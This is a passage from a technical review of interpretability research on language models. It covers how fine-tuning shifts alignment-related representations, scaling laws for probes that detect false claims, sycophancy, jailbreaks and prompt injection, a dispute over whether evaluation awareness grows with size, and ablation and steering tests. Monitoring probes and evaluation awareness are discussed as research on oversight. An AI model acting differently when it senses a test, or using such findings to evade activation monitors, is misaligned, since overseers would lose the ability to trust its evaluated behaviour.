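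This explanation does not extend easily to DPO. *RL's Razor* tested sampling from the current model and learning from bad answers separately, and found that sampling was what limited forgetting. DPO learns from bad answers but usually doesn't sample from the current model, so on this account it should behave more like SFT. The small movement in the DPO runs may instead be due to how little those runs changed the model's behaviour, or to DPO's loss, which compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point.

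Training order further complicates comparisons between training stages in released models. The evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3 also changed mostly during SFT, but SFT came first and turned a base model into an assistant, so the later stages had less left to change.

### Drift in alignment-related behaviour

Training on mathematics or programming can also change behaviours unrelated to the task. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on one task or the other, then tested them on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. Scores moved by 4.96 percentage points on average after SFT and 1.53 after RLVR. SFT clearly shifted 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure, and RLVR shifted three. SFT improved scores about as often as it worsened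 them.

For seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between the mean activations of positive and negative examples, divided by its value before training. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR largely preserved it. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

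Like uncorrected fragility, the ratio depends on the scale of the activations. Dividing the distance by the spread within each class would remove this dependence. The correlation is +0.81 for refusal but −0.78 for sycophancy, so a developer could not treat a shrinking distance as a general sign of deterioration. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the published confidence intervals for these correlations are too narrow.

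Across the intermediate SFT checkpoints, some behaviours, including sycophancy, got worse early and later partly recovered, but the activations kept moving further from those of the original model. A return to the old behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model has returned to its old internal state, which is another reason to track activations as well as behaviour.

Much of the gap between SFT and RLVR could come from the amount of training. On mathematics, SFT ran for 351 steps with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while RLVR ran for 150 steps at a constant 5 × 10⁻⁶. The optimizer, AdamW, typically changes each weight at each step by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The SFT learning rate averaged about half its peak, so SFT could have moved the weights about 4.7 times as far as RLVR on mathematics and about 2.1 times as far on programming.

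RLVR also included a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to SFT in two of the models, the strongest setting reduced average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty reduced beneficial changes along with harmful ones.

The training data also differed, since SFT used the datasets' reference solutions and RLVR used the model's own attempts. Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

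A fairer comparison would include ordinary SFT, SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO and online reinforcement learning. Researchers would compare checkpoints with equal changes in the target behaviour, measure the same units throughout, and repeat each run with several seeds. If the gap disappeared when SFT used the model's own answers, the data would have caused it, not the training objective.

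### Whether preserving representations helps

A model has to change to learn, so movement away from its original representations isn't necessarily harmful. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limiting this movement helps reward models, which are meant to score preferred answers higher. In its setup, called weak-to-strong training, a small model labelled pairs of answers and a larger model learned from those labels. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

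They added a penalty on the average squared difference between the larger model's last-layer activations at the answer tokens and those of a frozen copy from before training. The table compares this with a penalty on changes to the weights and with ordinary training, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset. Each number is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the small model that supplied the labels.

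| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on activation changes | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Both penalties improved results on the two datasets the model had not trained on. But of the three strengths Le and colleagues tried for the activation penalty, the weakest worked best, so holding the activations too close to their original values also did harm. This may be partly because the penalty penalizes every change equally, including harmless rotations.

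The average benefit was also much smaller than this example suggests. Across all the datasets and both model families, reward models tested on unfamiliar datasets fell short of a ceiling model trained on correct labels by 6.37 points without the penalty and 5.45 with it. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 remained 2.61 points less accurate than its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, whichever layer or penalty strength the researchers used. Le and colleagues do not claim that movement of the representations is the only cause of failure, and most of the shortfall remained when the penalty limited that movement. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling rules.

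## Comparing models of different sizes

Because few developers release training checkpoints, researchers also compare finished models of different sizes. If a property becomes steadily easier to read as models grow, they could predict how readable it will be in a model nobody has built yet. But models of different sizes don't share an architecture as checkpoints from one run do, so their probe and similarity scores can differ for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned.

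### What changes along with size

The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers of 896 activations each. The largest has 72 billion parameters and 80 layers of 8,192 activations each. A linear probe on one layer therefore has about nine times as many weights in the largest model. With 1,000 labelled examples, a probe on the largest model could generally fit any set of labels perfectly, while a probe on the smallest could not.

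Layers don't correspond across model sizes either. Layer 16 is two-thirds of the way through the smallest Qwen2.5 model but a fifth of the way through the largest, so researchers usually compare layers by relative depth. Wu and Wei fitted truth probes at every layer of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes and found the best layer between 64% and 80% of the way through. Using the last layer instead raised the probe error (1 − AUROC) by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest, so comparing last layers would have exaggerated the largest model's advantage over the smallest by 0.066.

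The amount of training data can also differ between model sizes. Wu and Wei found in Olmo 3 checkpoints that probe error falls as pretraining goes on. If a developer trains the larger model on more text, part of the apparent effect of size therefore comes from the longer training.

### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei wanted to predict probe error from a model's size and the number of labels. Existing safety datasets were too small or too easy. On 14 public ones, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million training examples. Besides the truth and harmful-request datasets described earlier, there are four others:

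- **Sycophancy:** a user states a true or false claim and the assistant agrees. The probe has to detect the false claims.
- **Policy violation:** the same content appears with a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't.
- **Jailbreak:** a harmful request and its harmless twin appear inside the same wrapper, such as a role-play persona or a simple cipher.
- **Prompt injection:** the same kinds of request appear inside an email, web page or other data that an AI agent might read.

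Probes were trained on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. One type was a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The other, CC++, used every layer at every token and scored a text by its highest smoothed token score.

With a million labels, the CC++ probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest. A power law fits the seven sizes well:

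*E*(*N*) = *A N*^(−α), with *A* = 0.15 and α = 0.22,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and the chance level of 0.5:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*), with *B* = 3,400,

where *D* is the number of labels. The last fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It reaches one half when *D* = *B*/√*N*, so probes on larger models need fewer labels.

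For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. With 10,000 labels, the remaining fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 26,458), or 0.114, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144.

The real Qwen2.5-7B did worse than this. Its measured error fell to 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and 0.15 at about 16,000, so at 10,000 labels it was between the two. It was still above 0.10 with a million labels. The 3B model needed only half as many labels as the 7B model to reach 0.20. The 7B model is wider than the 3B model but has fewer layers (28 compared with 36), so parameter count may be a poor summary of the difference between them. The power law describes the overall trend across the family, and its predictions for a single model can be noticeably wrong.

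The form of the law held in all five families, but the constants differed. The table gives results for the CC++ probe on truth. The last column is the floor that each family's fitted law gives for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling | *B* | Floor at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 404 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 1,252 | 0.072 |
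| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 3,427 | 0.094 |
| Olmo 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 2,848 | 0.106 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 1,449 | 0.086 |

At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 has about the same error as Qwen2.5 at 72 billion. The choice of family can matter as much as a ninefold difference in size, so a graph that pools one or two models from each family could show a trend in either direction. Some of the slopes are also uncertain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. It stabilised only with about four sizes spanning a tenfold range, which neither Olmo 3 nor Ministral 3 has.

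For Qwen2.5, each doubling multiplied the error by 0.75 on the harmful-request and sycophancy datasets and by 0.86 to 0.89 on the other four.

### Whether larger probes explain the gain

Probes on larger models have more weights, which might explain why they do better, but some of Wu and Wei's results count against this. If the extra weights helped only by adding fitting capacity, a more flexible probe on the same model should also do better. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the last-token probe changed AUROC by only −0.001 on average across 13 models. Larger models also needed fewer labels to cover half the distance to the floor, whereas a probe with more weights would normally need more.

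The number of layers doesn't explain the gain either. In three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, the larger model had the lower error on all six tasks, with both types of probe. Width is harder to rule out, because in a comparison across families, layer width predicted CC++ error on truth slightly better than parameter count did. Wider layers may simply have more room for separate directions. Projecting every model's activations onto the same number of dimensions would help test this, but it could also remove some of the signal.

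The choice of probe also changes the size of the effect. With a million labels, CC++ beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest Qwen2.5 model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. The last-token probe therefore makes small models look worse relative to large ones than CC++ does. With few labels, the last-token probe did better, leading by up to 0.28 at 32 labels on the largest model.

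### How well the laws extrapolate

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the error of the next larger one. With the most labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit.

But 0.02 is a generous margin when the error itself is around 0.06, and neighbouring sizes are similar enough that assuming no improvement is a reasonable guess. The law came within 25% of the measured value in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change, so it is useful, but its advantage for the next size up is moderate.

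The law's advantage is clearer for larger jumps in model size. From the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted the errors of the two largest to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change. For predictions at every number of labels, the figures were 39% and 9%.

Developers can also use the laws to choose a probe. Laws fitted to the models with up to 14 billion parameters predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe on Qwen2.5-32B at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

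Developers mostly monitor post-trained models, but laws fitted to base models are less reliable for these models. These laws overestimated the error in all 56 measurements of the Qwen2.5 Instruct models, by 0.084 on average. Truth was easier to read after post-training. In the Olmo 3 models, nearly all of this improvement at a million labels was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

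Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether to compare them by total or active parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Its last-token error was 0.044, while the family's law gives 0.028 for 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for 3 billion, so the model behaves like a dense model of intermediate size.

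### The dispute over evaluation awareness

None of the six datasets covers evaluation awareness, and two studies of it reached opposite conclusions. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it grows with model size according to a power law. They reported testing 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but the sizes they list account for only ten models.

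Manek (2026) tested 11 models in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* and found no such law. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe, its relative depth, and how often the model answered correctly when asked whether a prompt came from a test or real use.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
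| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5 |

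In Qwen2.5, the score peaks at 3 billion parameters and dips at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it falls steadily with size. With 400 test prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. The dip in Qwen2.5 and the fall in Gemma 2 are therefore probably real for these prompts, but the small differences between some of the other Qwen models may be noise. The dip may not be specific to evaluation awareness, since truth was also unusually hard to read in Qwen2.5-7B.

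The two studies used nearly the same data and probes. Both took the difference in mean activations on the same 203 pairs of prompts, tested the resulting direction on prompts from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and reported the best layer. But Chaudhary and colleagues measured how far AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, whereas Manek reported the highest AUROC. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would therefore count as strong in the earlier study but might be overlooked in the later one.

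The choice of models matters more. Three of the four families used to fit the power law included only one or two sizes each, too few to establish a slope within a family. Qwen2.5 is the only family in both studies, and neither study found an increase with size in it. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, citing its unusual results and reports that its training data contained benchmark questions.

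Leaving out a model family partly because its results look unusual makes the remaining trend look more universal than it is. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts. The models could not complete partial prompts accurately, and the test prompts were less predictable to them than similar prompts from the same benchmark. Both results are evidence against simple memorization, although the comparison prompts overlapped somewhat with the test prompts.

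The power law has weak support. Chaudhary and colleagues drew a smoothed trend line but reported no exponent or measure of fit. Their score also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law would have to stop holding at some size. Wu and Wei avoid this problem by fitting an error that falls towards zero.

Manek's results do not show that larger models are less aware of evaluation either. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer was layer 1 of 48, and the activations came from each layer's input. If the numbering starts at 1, as Manek states, the probe was applied to the token vectors before attention had combined them, so averaging its scores over the prompt amounts to a weighted word count. The probe's direction came from the activation at an answer letter, A or B, so at this layer it could reflect only the difference between the letters. Even if the numbering is off by one, only one layer had combined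 information from different words.

A peak this close to the input is more consistent with sensitivity to wording than with Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and therefore earlier. Chaudhary and colleagues found similar peaks at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-32B and layer 3 of Gemma 3 27B, so their results may also reflect wording.

Both studies also depend on one set of prompt pairs. Noël's experiments with Qwen2.5 showed that the score can rise or fall with model size depending on how those pairs describe a test and ordinary use. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the chat template substantially changed the score for GPT-OSS-20B. There is no good evidence yet that evaluation awareness becomes more or less readable as models grow.

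### Similarity between sizes

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers were similar across sizes, perhaps because they all have to assemble words from tokens. The middle layers of the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters were also fairly similar to those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

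Pythia-2.8B was the exception, as its middle layers had low similarity to those of every other model tested with at least 1 billion parameters, although Pythia's benchmark scores improved consistently with size. Brown and colleagues noted that each of its attention heads works with vectors of only 80 numbers, compared with 128 or 256 in the other models. This is a plausible cause, but they didn't test it by training a corrected version. The result matters for studies that use Pythia-2.8B as their largest model, including the one by Diehl Martinez and colleagues that found faster convergence in larger models.

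As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show which aspect of size matters, because Pythia's width and depth increase together and its larger models also predict text better.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. They argued that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can increase with model size even between unrelated representations.

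Part of the increase comes from width. For random activations and 10,000 inputs, the chance level of CKA is about 0.08 between two layers of 896 activations and 0.45 between two layers of 8,192. Depth also contributes when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because two 24-layer models have 576 pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400. In the bound that Gröger and colleagues derive, the increase from picking the best pair is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is only about 17% larger for the deeper models. Width therefore matters more in this example.

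Their correction applies the shuffling test to the best match by recording the highest score among all pairs of layers in each shuffle. It sets real scores below a chosen percentile of these values to 0 and rescales the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. If that cutoff were 0.45, a raw score of 0.60 would become 0.27.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall structure. But an input's nearest neighbours in one model still overlapped substantially with its nearest neighbours in another. The chance level for this overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) with *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, whatever the width of the models.

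The correction does not overturn the Pythia results. Brown and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for the chance level and compared individual pairs of layers instead of reporting only the best match. An increase in chance similarity with width also couldn't explain why one model was less similar to the others.

### Readability and the frequency of behaviour

Even if a behaviour were reliably easier to read from the activations of larger models, that would not show that larger models exhibit it more often. For Qwen2.5, the fitted error of Wu and Wei's sycophancy probe falls from about 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.02 in the largest. But the assistant's agreement is already written into every example, and the researchers designed the dataset so that half the examples contain false claims. The probe therefore measures how well a model's activations distinguish false claims from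 true ones, not how often the model would agree with false claims.

A model that represents falsehood more clearly could be either more or less sycophantic. Suppose a model agrees with 40% of users' claims, whether or not they are true. It could keep doing so even if its activations separated true claims from false ones perfectly. That representation would help it agree less often with false claims if post-training taught it to correct users' mistakes, but the rate could rise if post-training rewarded agreement. Earlier studies that Wu and Wei cite found that sycophancy increased with model size, while in their own data false claims also became easier to identify from the models' activations.

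In Manek's results, how well a probe performs on a model is only loosely related to the model's behaviour. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the best probe's AUROC and the accuracy of the models' own answers is −0.09. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest AUROC, 0.873, but its answers are no more accurate than chance. Gemma 2 2B has a lower AUROC but by far the most accurate answers.

The two columns use different scales, which exaggerates the gap in some models. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.873 corresponds to an accuracy of about 79% at the best cut-off, and 0.660 to about 61%. After this conversion, Llama 3.2 1B still has a large gap, though only 60% of its answers were in a usable form. Gemma 2 9B has almost no gap, and Gemma 2 2B's answers are more accurate than its probe would be.

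Asking a model to identify a test also doesn't measure whether it behaves differently during one. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without signs of testing at each model size and count how often the model's behaviour changes.

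## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first, *h*₁, is +1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if singular. The second, *h*₂, is +1 if the sentence begins with a capital letter and −1 if it doesn't. Later layers compute a score for "are" over "is", equal to 4*h*₁ + 0*h*₂. A probe can read capitalization from this layer perfectly, but changing *h*₂ doesn't change the score.

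A transformer's activations are likely to contain features that the model no longer uses. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a feature stays in the activations unless some layer removes it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can contain linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't require. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

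### Removal, steering and swapping

Let *d* be a direction of length 1. Removal, or ablation, deletes the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h · d*)*d*.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a direction that separates languages, and sets the activations' component along that direction to its average instead of zero. This disturbs the activations less if the average is far from zero.

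Steering pushes the activations along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*Δ*d*,

where Δ is the distance between the two class means along *d*. At *α* = 1, the push is as large as the average natural difference between the classes.

Swapping, or activation patching, takes the new value from another input with activations *h*ₛ:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*h*ₛ − *h*) *· d*)*d*.

Researchers can also swap the whole vector between two inputs, which usually differ in only one respect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, pairs a question about whether A causes B with one about whether B causes A.

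| Test | If the behaviour changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model relies on something in the removed directions | The model doesn't need the property at that layer, provided the removal was complete |
| Steering | The direction can influence the behaviour | The push was too weak, or the model uses another direction |
| Swapping | The swapped part can transfer the difference between the paired inputs | Other layers, positions or directions may carry the same difference |

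Steering is the weakest evidence that a model ordinarily uses a direction. Suppose the example layer has a third activation that is 0 for every real sentence but has a weight of 10 in the later calculation. Steering along that activation changes the verb, even though the model never uses it to choose the verb for a real sentence.

A probe's weights can also be the wrong direction to steer along. In the earlier example with *h*₁ = *y* + *n* and *h*₂ = *n*, the probe's weights were (1, −1). Steering along them would change both *h*₁ and *h*₂, although the property *y* affects only *h*₁. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the direction in which the activations vary with the property. Here the result is proportional to (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means.

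### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and influential form of the removal test. It uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear probe, removes the probe's directions, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do hardly better than guessing the most common label. The paper applied INLP to the final layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

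"Amnesic Probing" added two controls to its experiments on removing a property from a model's representations. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the model the true labels for the property and retrained its output layer, to check whether losing the property explained the drop in performance. The paper calls this check selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang calculate from control tasks.

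BERT's word accuracy was originally about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
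| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Part-of-speech information clearly mattered. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT and removed information about 12 parts of speech, the model often predicted nouns and verbs in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. Random damage probably would not produce such a specific error.

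The conclusion that grammatical relations matter has much weaker support. BERT has only 768 activations per token, so removing 738 directions leaves just 30, and removing random directions instead lowered accuracy almost as much. When the words were masked, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions, more than BERT has, and accuracy was 4.67% with both INLP and random removal.

The phrase result is also limited, because removing a property at the final layer tests only whether the output layer uses it. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries there lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing them from some middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its calculation.

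Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance. With only six properties, though, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a property just because a probe scores highly on it.

Later layers can also recover what a researcher removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible to the model, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If removing a property at one layer has no effect on behaviour, the model may have recovered it from information that the linear probes missed.

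### Why removing one direction isn't enough

Many studies remove only the probe's direction from the activations. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show why this can fail. Suppose the activations contain two copies of a property, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first. Removing its direction leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the second copy. The model's behaviour collapses if the model uses the first copy, even though the property is still available, and doesn't change if the model uses the second, even though the property may be essential. Neither result establishes whether the model needs the property.

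Jiang tested this on small networks that track a changing state as they process a sequence. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, it is the current order of three objects as they are rearranged. In the bracket task, it is the number of brackets still open. The networks had four layers of 128 activations and included transformers, two older recurrent architectures (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba.

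Jiang removed one direction from the activations and refitted the probe to the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that chance is zero, was within 0.02 of the original. Yet removing that direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by nearly a third. For parity and permutations, Jiang reports drops of at most 4.9%, which others might have taken as evidence that the networks didn't use the property. An appendix gives much larger drops for parity in what appears to be the same test, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the refitting result.

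For a property with two values, removing the difference between the class means is a better first step than removing a probe's weights, because a refitted probe can then recover almost nothing about the property. In Jiang's example, the difference points along (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies of the property.

Jiang instead used INLP with a limit of 100 directions. The table gives some of the results. The last two columns show what share of its above-chance accuracy the network lost.

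| Task and network | Directions removed | Refitted probe (%) | Chance (%) | Accuracy lost (%) | Lost with random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 | 50 | 97 | 0 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 98 | 2 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 | 50 | 97 | 0 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 93 | 59 |

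The two Mamba-2 results are the most convincing. After the removal, a linear probe could recover almost nothing and the network failed, whereas removing as many random directions did little harm. The LSTM also lost almost all its accuracy, but a refitted probe could still identify parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's reasoning, the drop doesn't show the LSTM needed the property, since much of it was still linearly readable. On the bracket task, 100 directions are most of the layer, so removing even random ones does a lot of damage. With only 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

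In one Mamba run on parity, INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer's activations, which left the probe at chance, but the network still solved the task. The network's answer at each position depends only on the last layer's activations there, so the information must have survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't read. Normalization before the output could have made it linear again, as it did for truth in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model.

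Larger models make complete removal harder. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the parity and bracket tasks and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. The probe reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the models still lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, compared with 2% and 1% when random directions were removed.

Swapping gave a clearer result in Mamba-130M. Jiang took the activation at one position in the second-to-last layer and inserted it into a run on a different sequence. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's score for the original answer on parity and 98.4% on brackets. The activation at that position therefore carries nearly everything the model needs for its answer. But swapping the whole vector can't show which part of it matters, and a near-complete transfer is unsurprising so close to the output.

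In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. A study that tests removal only at the layer where the probe is most accurate can therefore miss that the model uses the direction.

### When steering starts to work during pretraining

To find out when in training a model starts using what a probe finds, researchers have to repeat an intervention at many checkpoints. She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for Crystal, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, later published as *Linear Steerability in Language Models*. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue because the base models rarely gave meaningful replies.

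The researchers studied anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. For each emotion, they collected activations on short scenarios that expressed it and on scenarios that expressed another emotion. The steering vector was the first principal component of the differences between the two sets of activations. They added it to the top ten layers and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the reply expressed the emotion.

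Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect rose sharply. The vector for fear also started working relatively early. The vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust started working later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could induce it.

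She and colleagues also built steering vectors from correct and incorrect answers to four sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared the point at which steering improved accuracy with changes in a separability score, the dot product of the steering vector with new activations. The second column gives the stage of training at which this score jumped most between neighbouring layers.

| Questions | Largest jump in separability | Steering improves accuracy |
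|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 63% | 65% |
| RACE | 93% | 90% |
| ARC-Challenge | 99% | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | 100% | 98% |

The two dates are close, but they don't show that separability comes first. Steering was earlier in two cases and later in one. She et al. also list checkpoints that are about 4 to 8 percentage points apart, which is more than any of these differences.

### Comparing the two onsets

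For anger, the separability score was still low at 48% of training but high in the upper layers by 68%, when steering began to work. This looks quite different from Xun's results in Pythia, where probes succeeded long before steering had any consistent effect. The two studies used different concepts and models, and they also measured separability differently. Xun fitted probes to labelled examples, while She et al. measured separation along a principal component, so a probe trained on labels might have separated the same emotions much earlier.

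Their steering dates are also upper bounds on when the model could first respond to a suitable direction. At early checkpoints, the first principal component explained little more variation than the next few, so steering may have failed because the vector was poor. They also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. If Crystal's activations shrank during training, as those of OLMo-2 1B did, that strength would have had a larger relative effect later. Computing the vectors from labelled class means and measuring strengths in units of Δ would avoid both problems.

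Other studies support a link between separability and steering in finished models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were further apart, relative to their spread, along the line joining their means. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found similar correlations across model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

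But steering can fail even when a probe can separate the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also applied the model's own readout directly to a middle layer to measure whether it could already distinguish a concept. For five kinds of fact in Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could find the concept but the readout could not, and steering had no effect. This fits He and colleagues' finding that Pythia represented singular and plural subjects before its readout could use the distinction. It would also explain why steering should usually start to work later than a probe does.

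The direction that best separates examples may not be the best one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting formatting instructions. The average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, had a steering success score of 0.530. The difference of means separated the examples best but scored only 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. Separability may help predict which concepts can be steered, even if it doesn't identify the best direction for steering each one.

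### Objections to steering evidence

Any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its output, so researchers compare the chosen direction with random directions of the same length. A direction that has a larger effect than all five random directions it is compared with has a *p*-value of 1/6, whereas Jiang's 500 random directions allow a value of about 0.002. Random directions also tend to miss the few dimensions along which activations vary most. Jiang therefore also tested random directions with about the same variance as the probe's, and removing these did almost no harm.

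Outperforming random controls doesn't show what a direction represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The steering vectors' average advantage over the random ones was 4.94 standardized units with the original answer labels but zero when the labels were reversed. A vector that appeared to control an answer's meaning was therefore partly controlling its label.

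Strong steering can also damage fluency. In one of She and colleagues' examples, a user insults the chat model. With happiness steering at strength 40 on 11 layers, the model's reply expresses delight that the user likes it. At strength 60 on 15 layers, the reply consists of repeated fragments about sharing and sunny weather. A judge that rates only happiness might give the second reply a high score.

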